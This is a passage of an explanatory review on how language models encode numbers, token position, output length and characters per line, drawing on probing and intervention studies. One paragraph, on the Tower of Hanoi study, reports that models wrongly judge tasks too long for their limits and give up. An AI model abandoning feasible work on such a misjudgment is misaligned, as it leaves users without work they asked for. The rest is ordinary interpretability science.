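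Ganguli and Simoncelli's predictions agreed well with data on five visual and auditory attributes, such as pitch and edge orientation, but number was not among them. A logarithmic scale also does not prove efficient coding. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) derives such scales from the opposite consideration, that an animal tuned to one environment's statistics would be at a disadvantage in another.

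### Which premises hold for language models

The argument depends on a distribution close to 1/s and a limit on resources. To check the distribution, Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1000 in 500,000 web documents, used as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data. The frequency of a number n fell roughly as n^−0.77. Long and Odic (2025), in *Evidence for a Low Number Prior in Children's Intuitive Number Sense*, describe the number of objects in natural scenes as also following a falling power law, with small numbers the most common, and they found that both children and adults expect low numbers.

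Cacioli considers 0.77 close enough to 1 to predict approximately logarithmic compression. But for exactly 0.77, Ganguli and Simoncelli's formula gives a scale that grows as n^0.23. On that scale, the distance from 100 to 1000 is nearly three times the distance from 1 to 10, while on a logarithmic scale the two are equal. The text statistics therefore predict strong compression that is not quite logarithmic.

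The premise about limits is more doubtful. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* (Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, 2026) found that people judge numbers less precisely when the numbers in the experiment span a wider range, and that the size of this effect depends on the task. This is consistent with the brain balancing the reward for precision against the resources it requires. A transformer uses no more energy for a larger activation, although its residual stream has a fixed number of dimensions, which numbers have to share with everything else.

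Training may make such limits unnecessary. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed mathematically that gradient descent favours sensitivity to common features even when coding resources are otherwise unconstrained. Their experiments used networks that recognise objects in images, so this is only a plausible mechanism for numbers in text.

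### How one model can give four answers

An invented code with three coordinates shows how the findings can coexist:

h(n) = (10 · ln n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

Suppose a model represents each number n with three coordinates. The first is 10 ln n, and the other two place the last digit on a circle, with 9 next to 0. Between 1 and 1000 the first coordinate changes by 69, while the circle is only 2 units across, so a method that picks out the direction of largest variation will find the logarithmic line. A linear probe will recover ln n perfectly, a circular probe will recover the last digit, and a search for periodic patterns will find one that repeats every ten numbers. Exact arithmetic would have to rely on the circle, because 500 and 501 are only 0.02 apart on the line but 0.62 apart on the circle.

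In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a number line in six models. They gave the models prompts that copied numbers, such as "12=12, 95=95, 1003=1003, 104=", and recorded the state at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around successive powers of ten. They projected the states onto a line using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the states vary most. They then fitted the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows. This factor is 10 for linear spacing, 1 for logarithmic spacing, and below 1 for even stronger compression. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which looks for a direction in which the states vary together with the numbers.

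| Model | Growth of gaps, PCA | Growth of gaps, PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Mistral's representation of numbers looks logarithmic with PCA and roughly linear with PLS, although the PLS figure is very uncertain (±8.28). PLS finds less compression because its target is the uncompressed number. PCA has no target, but its line accounted for only 31% to 60% of the variation, and the rest could include circular structure.

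Length is another possible explanation. Numbers around each power of ten have about one more digit than those around the previous one, so a model that encoded only the number of digits would appear to have a logarithmic number line. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested random letter strings of matching lengths as a control. In Mistral and Pythia, the PCA line ordered these strings almost as well as it ordered numbers, but it did much less well in three of the other four models.

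*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) conflicts little with logarithmic compression, despite its title. The researchers trained linear probes to predict log₂ n, not n, on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and the probes' estimates correlated strongly with the true values. A linear readout therefore recovers the logarithm. Cacioli, who does see a conflict, describes the probes as favouring a linear target and explains the difference by noting that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

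These probes capture a number's approximate size but rarely its exact value. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, fewer than half of the estimates came within 1% of the right number at any layer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) also used the logarithm as the target and reported a typical error of 2.3% on artificial prompts, but 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Even a 1% error on 500 is off by five, which is too imprecise for exact addition.

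Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked at the digits separately. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. It was also about as accurate at comparing numbers that differed only in the last digit (94%) as numbers that differed only in the hundreds digit (92%). If the model used a purely logarithmic scale, numbers that differed only in the last digit should be much harder to compare.

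A separate probe for each digit position mapped the model's internal state to the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)), where t is the digit's value. For numbers up to 2000, these probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama has one token for each number up to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into digits, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain the circles. Moving a state to the opposite side of one digit's circle should shift that digit by 5, turning 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the expected number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low success rate suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways.

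A circle can be described by a pair of waves, so digit circles are closely related to the sinusoidal codes that other researchers report. A wave that repeats every ten numbers identifies the last digit, while one that repeats every thousand indicates approximate size. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which feed-forward layers used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and attention layers used fast ones for remainders. Some of that work describes the combined code as a helix, a line with circles wound around it, which is also the shape of the invented code above.

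*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared four readouts of the starting vectors for 0 to 999: linear, logarithmic, binary and sinusoidal. Each was scored on whether it recovered the exact integer for numbers left out of its training. The sinusoidal readout was almost perfect for most models and consistently beat the others. Exact scoring favours it, because a good estimate of size that is off by one counts as a failure. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which showed little of the sinusoidal pattern but still got fewer than 0.4% of additions and subtractions wrong, so a clear sinusoidal pattern isn't necessary for arithmetic. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns across three model families and in later layers, including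 when the numbers appeared in ordinary sentences.

However, the presence of waves alone proves little. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. An older type of network, the LSTM, also developed strong waves, but a linear probe could not recover remainders from them. When the researchers trained small transformers on text in which every number was replaced with a random draw that kept the overall frequencies, the waves remained, but the remainders could no longer be decoded. A usable digit code thus depends on the contexts in which numbers appear, not only on how common they are.

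Models' similarity judgments show the same mixture. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models how similar two numbers are, for every pair from 0 to 999. On average, logarithmic distance explained about 61% of the variation in the answers. The number of digits that must change to turn one number into the other explained 21% by itself, and the two measures together explained 73%. With linear instead of logarithmic distance, the combined figure fell to 57%.

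### Cacioli's test of the logarithm

Cacioli's experiments, published in March 2026, are the most direct test of the analogy with animals. Cacioli gave the two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 in sentences such as "The number 40 is a quantity", as well as 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1000 kilometres. Cacioli then averaged each model's states for each value over five sentences and measured the gap between the averages for every pair of values n1 and n2. If the spacing is linear, the gaps should follow |n1 − n2|, and if it is logarithmic, they should follow |ln n1 − ln n2|.

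A logarithm fitted better than a straight line in all 96 cases, which covered two models, three kinds of magnitude and the 16 layers in the second half of each network. In Llama's best layers for numbers, the logarithm explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the straight line. A power law n^β approaches a logarithm as β approaches zero, and the best β for numbers was about 0.01. For durations, a power law fitted better than the logarithm in 13 of the 32 cases. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which also had logarithmic spacing, but with a looser fit.

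Cacioli's controls rule out some simpler explanations. Magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation independently of the number of digits, which accounted for 8% to 15%. Nouns matched to the numbers in frequency showed no comparable ordering, so word frequency alone doesn't produce the numbers' ordering.

The choice of numbers made digit circles hard to see, though. The only tested number above 10 that doesn't end in zero is 15, so the circle for the last digit could hardly contribute to the distances. Cacioli planned a separate search for waves only if all the simple scales fitted badly, and at least one didn't, so the search never took place. The results show that approximate size dominates the distances between widely spaced numbers, which is compatible with Levy and Geva's circles.

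The link to efficient coding is weaker. A β of 0.01 is well below the 0.23 that the formula gives for the measured text statistics, so these statistics don't fully account for the compression. Cacioli suggests that the shared residual stream forces the models to compress numbers more. The distances may also exaggerate the compression, because if the states lie along a curve, the straight line between two distant numbers is shorter than the path along the curve. Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, since no model was trained on text with a different distribution of numbers. Fu and colleagues did alter the training text, but they examined waves rather than compression.

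Weber's law also depends on noise. In a follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli measured how much the state for each number varied between the five sentences. This spread shrank slightly as the number grew, with exponents between −0.03 and −0.05. The linear account of Weber's law requires an exponent of 1, meaning that the spread grows in proportion to the number. Cacioli concludes that the models share the spacing of biological codes but not their noise. But on a scale that is already logarithmic, Weber's law requires constant noise, or an exponent of zero, which is close to the measured values.

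The departure was clearer along the direction in which the numbers varied most. The exponent there was −0.19 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the spread at 1000 was about a quarter of the spread at 1. This may be because common numbers occur in more varied contexts, as the spread closely followed how often each number appears in text. Differences between sentences are only a rough substitute for neural noise, since a model, unlike a neuron, always responds to the same input in the same way.

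### Whether the models use the logarithmic scale

Cacioli tested the models' behaviour by asking which of two quantities was larger when they were written differently, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy depended on the ratio of the two quantities. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli cites for people. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference, and its estimated Weber fraction was 0.53. Of the two main models, only Llama resembled people in this respect. Qwen's estimate was 0.18, but its 95% confidence interval, from 0.04 to 1.53, is too wide for the estimate to be informative.

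Llama's Weber fraction of 0.20 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36 and the accuracies don't follow the curve that Weber's law predicts. An observer with that Weber fraction and constant noise on a logarithmic scale should be right about 57% of the time when one quantity is 5% larger than the other, and almost always when it is three times as large. Llama was right 75% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second. Something other than closeness in magnitude, perhaps the unusual wording, must have caused many of its errors.

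Llama and Mistral performed at chance on durations and distances, although the spacing of their states was just as logarithmic. They may be unable to use the scale, or they may have failed because the questions also required converting units, for example to compare one year with 200 days. Cacioli found that the states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and two minutes, were less alike than the states for different amounts in the same unit. The apparent logarithmic scale for time may therefore come largely from the unit words, since longer durations come with larger units. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not.

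The intervention experiments also show that the layer with the strongest logarithmic pattern can differ from the layer where shifting the model's states along that pattern most affects its answers. Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number, shifted the model's internal states along the probe's direction, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was still modest, the average change was 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of shifting along random directions. In layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the probe's direction had barely more effect than a random one. Mistral's early layer also responded more than its late one.

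The models may not use their clearest number line to compare numbers. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that changing a number's state in a late layer comes too late to affect the answer, however well organised the states are. When they patched Mistral's states during addition, changing the number tokens mattered only in early layers, and by the late layers the relevant information had moved to the last token of the prompt. Cacioli's probe may also have found a direction the models don't use, because many different directions fit 26 numbers perfectly in 4,096 dimensions. The layer comparison was also exploratory. The test Cacioli had planned in advance failed because its comparisons were so easy for the models that the intervention did not change their answers.

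### From printed numbers to running quantities

A written number is one token or a short sequence of tokens, and common numbers such as "40" appear many times in a model's training data. But the model has to compute a count of forty characters itself, so a logarithmic code for "40" is poor evidence of how it encodes the count.

Efficient coding predicts that the two could differ, because the spacing between values should depend on how often each value occurs. If most lines in a text are nearly full, the 10th and 60th character positions are about equally common, so the predicted scale for position in a line is close to linear. Far more documents reach their 100th token than their 100,000th, so the predicted scale for elapsed context is compressed. It would be logarithmic if the share of documents longer than t tokens fell as 1/t.

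To work out how much of a token budget printed in the prompt is left, a model has to relate a written number to a count that it has kept in some other form. Small models have trouble even comparing two numbers written in different notations. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven of them questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear probe could tell from the models' internal states which number was larger in at least 93% of cases, but the models answered only 50% to 70% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on such questions raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

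## How a model represents how far into the context it is

A transformer can use word order without tracking how many tokens it has read. For example, an attention head can pick out the token three places back whether that token is the 50th or the 5,000th. The model's internal state may also contain a total that a probe can read, even if the model answers badly when a user asks how long the conversation is. Using word order, storing a total that a probe can read and reporting that total are separate abilities, and most experiments test only one of them.

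### Position vectors and rotations

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has one learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions it can process, and adds it to the vector of the token there. In the smallest version, each vector has 768 numbers. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) plotted the position vectors and found that they form a helix, with the first positions at one end and the last at the other. Three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance. The token vectors lie mostly in the remaining dimensions, so a token's position barely interferes with its meaning. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models compared had a clear helix.

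Gurnee and colleagues explain why a coil works better than a straight line, although a line would be simpler. Neighbouring positions must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise. A coil can fit many such positions into a small region, whereas a line would have to be very long. Transformers also rescale their internal states before using them, which removes most of the difference between a long vector and an even longer one in the same direction. Gibson (2025) found that the length of GPT-2's position vectors varies only moderately after the first 100 tokens, as this explanation would predict.

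In OpenAI's versions of GPT-2, the representations of the earliest positions are further apart than those of later ones. This resembles the compressed scales in the brain, but Yedidia did not fit a scale to the spacing. Versions retrained at Stanford did not clearly show this pattern.

A table also covers only a limited number of positions. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) points out that training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training text, because they never enter the computation. A model with such a table therefore learns nothing about those positions.

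Many newer models use rotary encoding instead, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, according to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025). An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing two vectors, a query q from the current token and a key k from the earlier one. Rotary encoding first turns each vector by an angle proportional to its position. If R is the rotation for one step, the score for a query at position t and a key at position i is

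(Rᵗq) · (Rⁱk) = q · (Rⁱ⁻ᵗk)

The attention score depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them. Suppose q and k are two-dimensional, have length one and point the same way before rotation, and each step in position turns them by 0.1 radians. At positions 50 and 47 the score is cos 0.3, or about 0.955, and it is the same at positions 5,000 and 4,997. Real heads rotate many pairs of dimensions, each at its own speed.

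The T5 model has logarithmic compression built into its measure of distance. It adds a learned number to each attention score, chosen by the distance between the two tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi et al., 2023) gives the rule. With the original settings, each distance from 0 to 15 has its own number. Longer distances share 16 more numbers, in logarithmically widening ranges, and the last range covers every distance above 112. The model can therefore treat distances of 10 and 11 differently, but not 100 and 110. Engineers chose this scale, so it isn't evidence that compression emerges from training.

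### Position from the causal mask

Neither rotary encoding nor T5's rule gives the model a count of the tokens so far, but the model can derive one from the causal mask, which keeps attention heads from attending to later tokens. A head averages over 10 tokens at position 10 and over 1,000 tokens at position 1,000.

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can track position without any explicit position signal. A model with 1.3 billion weights and no such signal predicted text almost as well as one with learned position vectors, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10 compared with 13.05. The paper also tested models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides. In these models every position averages over the same number of tokens, and without position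 signals the perplexity was 147 instead of about 4.

The researchers then trained a small neural network on each layer to predict a token's position between 0 and 1,023. On the first layer, the predictions were no better than chance. By the middle layer, they were about as accurate as in the model with learned vectors, although they became less precise further into the text. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The prediction error at that token (the loss, on a logarithmic scale) rose from about 4 to about 11. Haviv and colleagues conclude that the model depends on this position information. However, shuffling changes the order of the earlier tokens but not their number, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model depends on the count.

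Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a single attention head can compute a signal for the total. Suppose the text begins with a special start marker, as it does in many models. The head gives every token the same score, so at position t each of the t tokens has a weight of 1/t. It extracts the value 1 from the marker and 0 from every other token. Its output is

(1/t) · 1 + (1/t) · 0 + … + (1/t) · 0 = 1/t

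The feed-forward network in the same layer can turn 1/t into t. A head in a later layer can then subtract one position from another to get a distance, so the total can also provide order information.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models without position signals, the attention patterns most resembled those of T5, which suggests that the models mainly used relative distance. These models did best on problems longer than those in training. Rotary models did about as badly as models with fixed position vectors, even though rotary scores depend only on distance.

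A model doesn't have to learn the signal. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors into a network with random weights. Its attention was almost even, so the output at position m was roughly an average of m unrelated vectors. The variance of such an average is proportional to 1/m. A probe could estimate a token's position among 512 from these outputs, and it did better in networks with more layers. In a model trained on text, the lowest layer still showed nearly the same decline in variance, but higher layers deviated from it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on the similarity between the internal vectors of nearby tokens.

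### How quickly the signal saturates

The output of the head in the proof changes less and less from one token to the next:

1/t − 1/(t + 1) = 1/(t(t + 1))

The table compares this with a logarithmic code.

| Position t | Output 1/t | Change in 1/t at the next token | Change in ln t at the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000010 | 0.0010 |

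Computers store numbers with limited precision. Around position 1,000, a signal equal to 1/position is about 0.001. In bfloat16, a common format for language models, the possible values near 0.001 are about 0.0000076 apart, so about eight neighbouring positions share one stored value. Near position 100, each position still has its own value.

This rounding alone would make the code roughly follow Weber's law, because the steps in bfloat16 shrink along with the number. About eight positions share a value near position 1,000, and about 600 do near position 100,000, which is a similar proportion. But the residual stream also carries the model's other computations, which can make the rounding coarser. If the head adds 1/t to a coordinate that already holds the value 1, the available steps are 0.0078, and the contribution rounds away completely from position 256 onwards. Kazemnejad and colleagues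 avoid this in their proof by reserving an empty coordinate for position.

A signal of 1/t is a monotonic code, like that of the neurons in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area that fire more slowly as the number of dots grows. In the logarithmic description of those neurons, the firing rate falls by 3.7 spikes per second each time the number of dots doubles. The attention head's output saturates instead of changing logarithmically, falling by 0.5 between positions 1 and 2 but by only 0.005 between positions 100 and 200.

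With constant noise, the smallest detectable difference in position therefore grows roughly with the square of the position, whereas under Weber's law it grows in proportion to the position. Suppose later layers can detect differences of 0.001 in the output. They can then distinguish position 10 from 11 and position 100 from 112, but they can't distinguish position 500 from later positions before 1,000, or position 1,000 from any later position. The feed-forward network can convert 1/t into a logarithm, but this stretches the noise along with the signal. Counting from a more recent marker works better. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that use the last line break this way to track position in a line.

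Current models with rotary encoding show a similar decline. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. They fitted each head's attention using only the distance between tokens, with a separate free value for every distance, then measured how much more variance the tokens' absolute positions explained. For the most affected head, the gain was 5% in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. In Llama the average effect was about the same for random tokens as for normal text, so it doesn't depend on what the text is about.

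The effect was largest in the first five positions. It was about a quarter as large in the next seven and had halved again by the 25th token, after which little remained. The function 1/t also falls early, from 1 at the first position to 0.04 at the 25th. In the first five positions, the causal mask accounted for 80% of the effect in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the rest to the residual stream, and especially to the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its state is identical in every text that starts with the same marker. Heads that attend to it therefore pass on a fixed signal. The passages were too short to show what happens in contexts of thousands of tokens. The measure also covers only attention, so the internal states could contain a position signal that has little influence on where the heads attend.

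### Probes of elapsed output

A model writing an answer could use a count of the tokens since the answer began, as well as a count of all the tokens in the context. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for a count that starts with the answer in models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families as they shortened single sentences. For each generated token, they recorded outputs from several parts of the network and the token's position in the summary. They then trained a small neural network with 100 hidden units to predict the position from those outputs. Such a probe can find curved codes that a linear probe would miss.

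The attention output of the second layer was the most informative, explaining between 94% and 99% of the variance in the token's position in nearly all combinations of model and prompt. The last layer's attention output usually explained between 72% and 95%. Instructions about length made little difference to the results from the full output, so the models seem to track how much output they have produced whether or not the prompt mentions length.

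In the first layer, the attention output alone was also highly informative about position, but after the model added it to the token's own vector, the probe explained at most about a third of the variance. The position signal is probably small compared with the information about the token itself, and a code such as 1/t loses precision in that case.

The high scores come from short outputs. In one example, the model summarized a 22-word source in seven words. A probe that works over a few dozen tokens may be useless over thousands. However, Moon and colleagues probed every token, and a fixed plan for the answer's length cannot explain a number that rises throughout the answer. *LARFT* (2026) looks for such a plan at the first generated token and for a record of the length so far at the last, where the planned and actual lengths may be equal. A probe at the last token may therefore be unable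 to distinguish the record from the plan.

No single unit came close to the accuracy of the second layer's full attention output in Llama-2-13B-Chat. The best of its 5,120 units explained 11% of the variance without a length instruction, and 38% when the prompt gave the length of the source, the number of tokens to keep and the number to delete. The count is therefore spread across many units, as number is in the populations of neurons recorded in monkeys.

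To test whether these units affect length, Moon and colleagues multiplied the most informative ones by factors between −10 and 10 while the model was writing. With the detailed prompt, positive factors made summaries shorter and negative factors made them longer. In the example above, a factor of 10 shortened the summary from seven words to six, and a factor of −10 lengthened it to 19. Scaling the least informative units had no clear effect. The changes in length are causal evidence that the most informative units influence when the model stops.

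Scaling the units is weaker evidence that they work as a counter. Multiplying a unit by −10 puts the model in a state that may never occur naturally, and in some cases the same factor produced a summary that ended almost at once or ran its words together. Without a length instruction, positive factors didn't shorten the output. In newer models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, the method worked only after fine-tuning on the task. Probes had already scored highly on these models before fine-tuning, so a readable count does not guarantee control over length.

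### Asking a model for its own count

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) needed models that could judge when their context was filling up. In *Context Language Models*, they gave three models the same 50 inputs of different lengths and asked for the number of tokens in the current context. For longer inputs, the models kept giving particular estimates, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate, while GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths.

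The models' estimates cluster at a few odd values, which look more like familiar answers than noisy readings of a smooth internal signal. Noisy readings should scatter around the true length, and scatter more widely as the input grows. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models learned the repeated values from token counts in their training data. The study did not probe the models' internal states on the same inputs, so it can't show whether the internal signal was too weak or whether the models failed to convert it into a number.

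Shao and colleagues also placed a true token count 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the input. The count improved the models' estimates, more so the closer it was to the end. This could happen even if the models' internal measure were no better, because they would only have to estimate the tokens after the count. A model that misjudges a 20,000-token input by 30% is off by 6,000 tokens. If it sees a correct count at token 15,000, the same 30% error on the remaining 5,000 tokens is only 1,500. Because the hints worked so well, the researchers supplied them to the models in their system, much as some providers print a running countdown.

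Models also misjudge the length of their own output. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2025 solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens its solution had required. The estimates averaged 24% too high after attempts in which the model complained that the task was too long for its limits, and 19% too low after the others. The researchers interpret this as poor judgment of how many tokens a task needs, and argue that overestimates lead models to give up. But the models made these estimates in hindsight, and a model that had just described the task as too long may have given a higher number to match.

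Position in the context is hard to estimate in tokens because tokens vary in length. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer and the kind of text. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured between 2.4 and 5.5 bytes per token in different documents, where a byte is about one English letter. If a model has learned from its training data that a token is about four bytes, and it estimates length from the amount of text, it will estimate 6,000 tokens for a 10,000-token document with 2.4 bytes per token and 13,750 for one with 5.5. An internal signal such as 1/t avoids this problem because it depends on the number of the model's own tokens. However, the token counts in the training data often come from other tokenizers, so they are an unreliable guide to which number goes with which internal state.

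The number of bytes per token hardly changes within a document, so the model can also use a count printed partway through to estimate how much text a token covers, and apply that estimate to the rest.

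## How a model counts the characters in a line and the space left

To wrap text at a fixed width, a model has to count characters rather than tokens and restart the count on every line. Such text is common in training data, for example in source code, emails and court rulings. Gurnee and colleagues traced this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the lengths of single tokens to the decision to break a line, and tested several of the steps by changing the model's internal state.

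### The line that breaks before "aluminum"

Their main example is a passage about chemistry, wrapped at 50 characters. Its third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. That leaves eight, and "aluminum" needs nine including the space before it, so a line break should come next. In another version with atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which needs only four characters, so it fits.

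The passage's first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the line width could be anything from 49 to 52. If it is 51 or 52, "aluminum" would still fit. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

For systematic tests, the researchers rewrapped varied prose so that each line broke at the last word boundary within k characters, for every k from 15 to 150 in steps of five. They made little progress at first with probes and patching alone, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They learned what to look for from an attribution graph, a map of which features strengthen or weaken which others on a particular prompt. In the aluminum example, features for the current character count and the width of the previous line activated features for the space left. These combined with a feature for the planned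 word "aluminum" to activate a feature that makes a line break more likely.

### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity of each feature in a dictionary of 10 million at every character count. They found ten features with smooth tuning curves that depended strongly on the count. Two of them were active on the word "called", one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active at once. The tuning curves widen as the preferred count rises, like those of number neurons in monkeys.

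The number of features that cover a range can depend on the dictionary, but here dictionaries of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges. There was some splitting, as three features responded between about 20 and 45 characters, one at every line width, one mostly in wide lines and one mostly near the end of a line.

The researchers also averaged the residual stream in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a single twisting curve, the count manifold, which looks like a helix in its three main dimensions. When the researchers rebuilt the curve from the ten features alone, it had almost the same shape, with slight kinks near each feature. The features work like markers along the curve, and the mix of the two or three active ones gives the position between markers.

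A set of 150 probes, one for each count, typically missed the true count by about five characters. This is consistent with the result for the straight-line probe, which explained 98.5% of the variance. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be 43, and the unexplained 1.5% would correspond to an error of 5.3 characters. A probe can therefore explain nearly all the variance and be too imprecise to determine whether a nine-character word fits in the eight characters left. But these probes read an early layer, and the count becomes more precise in later ones.

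To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers erased the directions it occupies from one early layer, and compared this with erasing random directions. The predictions suffered badly only where the next token was a line break. In a finer test on the aluminum example, they replaced the average state for the true count with the average state for another count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Changing only the six dimensions of the curve in three neighbouring early layers was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This substitution moves the state from one point on the curve to another, whereas steering along a straight direction can move it off the curve. In *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds*, Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that interventions work best when the state stays on the curve. They developed methods for finding where such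 a curve ends and applied them to the character counts of open models.

### Why the curve bends and ripples

Like GPT-2's helix of position vectors, the curve keeps neighbouring points further apart than a straight line of limited length could. A simplified example shows by how much. Suppose no vector may be longer than one, and 150 counts have to fit. In five dimensions, the counts can lie on a rippled circle made of two waves:

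v(n) = (1, √2·cos θ, √2·sin θ, √2·cos 2θ, √2·sin 2θ) / √5, with θ = 2πn/150

| Arrangement of the 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the centre | 1 | 0.013 |
| Plain circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Rippled circle | 5 | 0.059 |
| A separate dimension for each count | 150 | 1.414 |

The last arrangement separates the counts best, but it takes up 150 dimensions that the residual stream needs for other information. It also makes 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so a small error in the estimate is as bad as a large one.

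Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model's curve is a good compromise between these extremes. Ideally, the vector for each count would resemble those of its neighbours and be unrelated to all others. With only a few dimensions this is impossible, and the closest approximation produces ripples. In the five-dimensional example, the similarity of two counts that are d apart is

(1 + 2·cos θ + 2·cos 2θ) / 5, with θ = 2πd/150

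The similarity between the vectors for two counts falls from 1 to 0 at a distance of 30, reaches −0.25 at 45, returns to 0 at 60 and rises to 0.2 at 75. It overshoots zero because it is the sum of a few slow waves, and a single peak with zeros everywhere else would require many waves, some of them fast. The researchers found the same rebound in the model's averages, probes and features. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. These points also settled into a rippled curve.

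Other causes can produce ripples. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words that lie on a scale, such as months and years. They assumed that how often two such words occur together depends only on the distance between them on the scale, and proved that simple models trained on these frequencies represent the words with a series of waves. The slow waves form the overall loop or arc, and the faster ones form the ripples.

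The proof is about words, so it doesn't directly apply to a running character count. But in this theory the curve ripples even when there are enough dimensions for every wave, so a rippled curve alone isn't evidence that the model is short of dimensions. The rebound in similarity is better evidence, because it requires some of the faster waves to be missing or weak.

Both explanations assume that similarity depends only on the difference between two counts. This would make all tuning curves equally wide, but the model's curves widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues found that pure waves explained up to 10% less of the variance than the best curve with the same number of dimensions, and they attribute the gap to this widening.

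### From token lengths to a count

Each token's starting vector already contains the token's length in characters. When these vectors are averaged separately for each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages form a circle with a ripple. Some features respond to short, medium or long words. The model still has to add up the lengths, even though attention heads compute averages.

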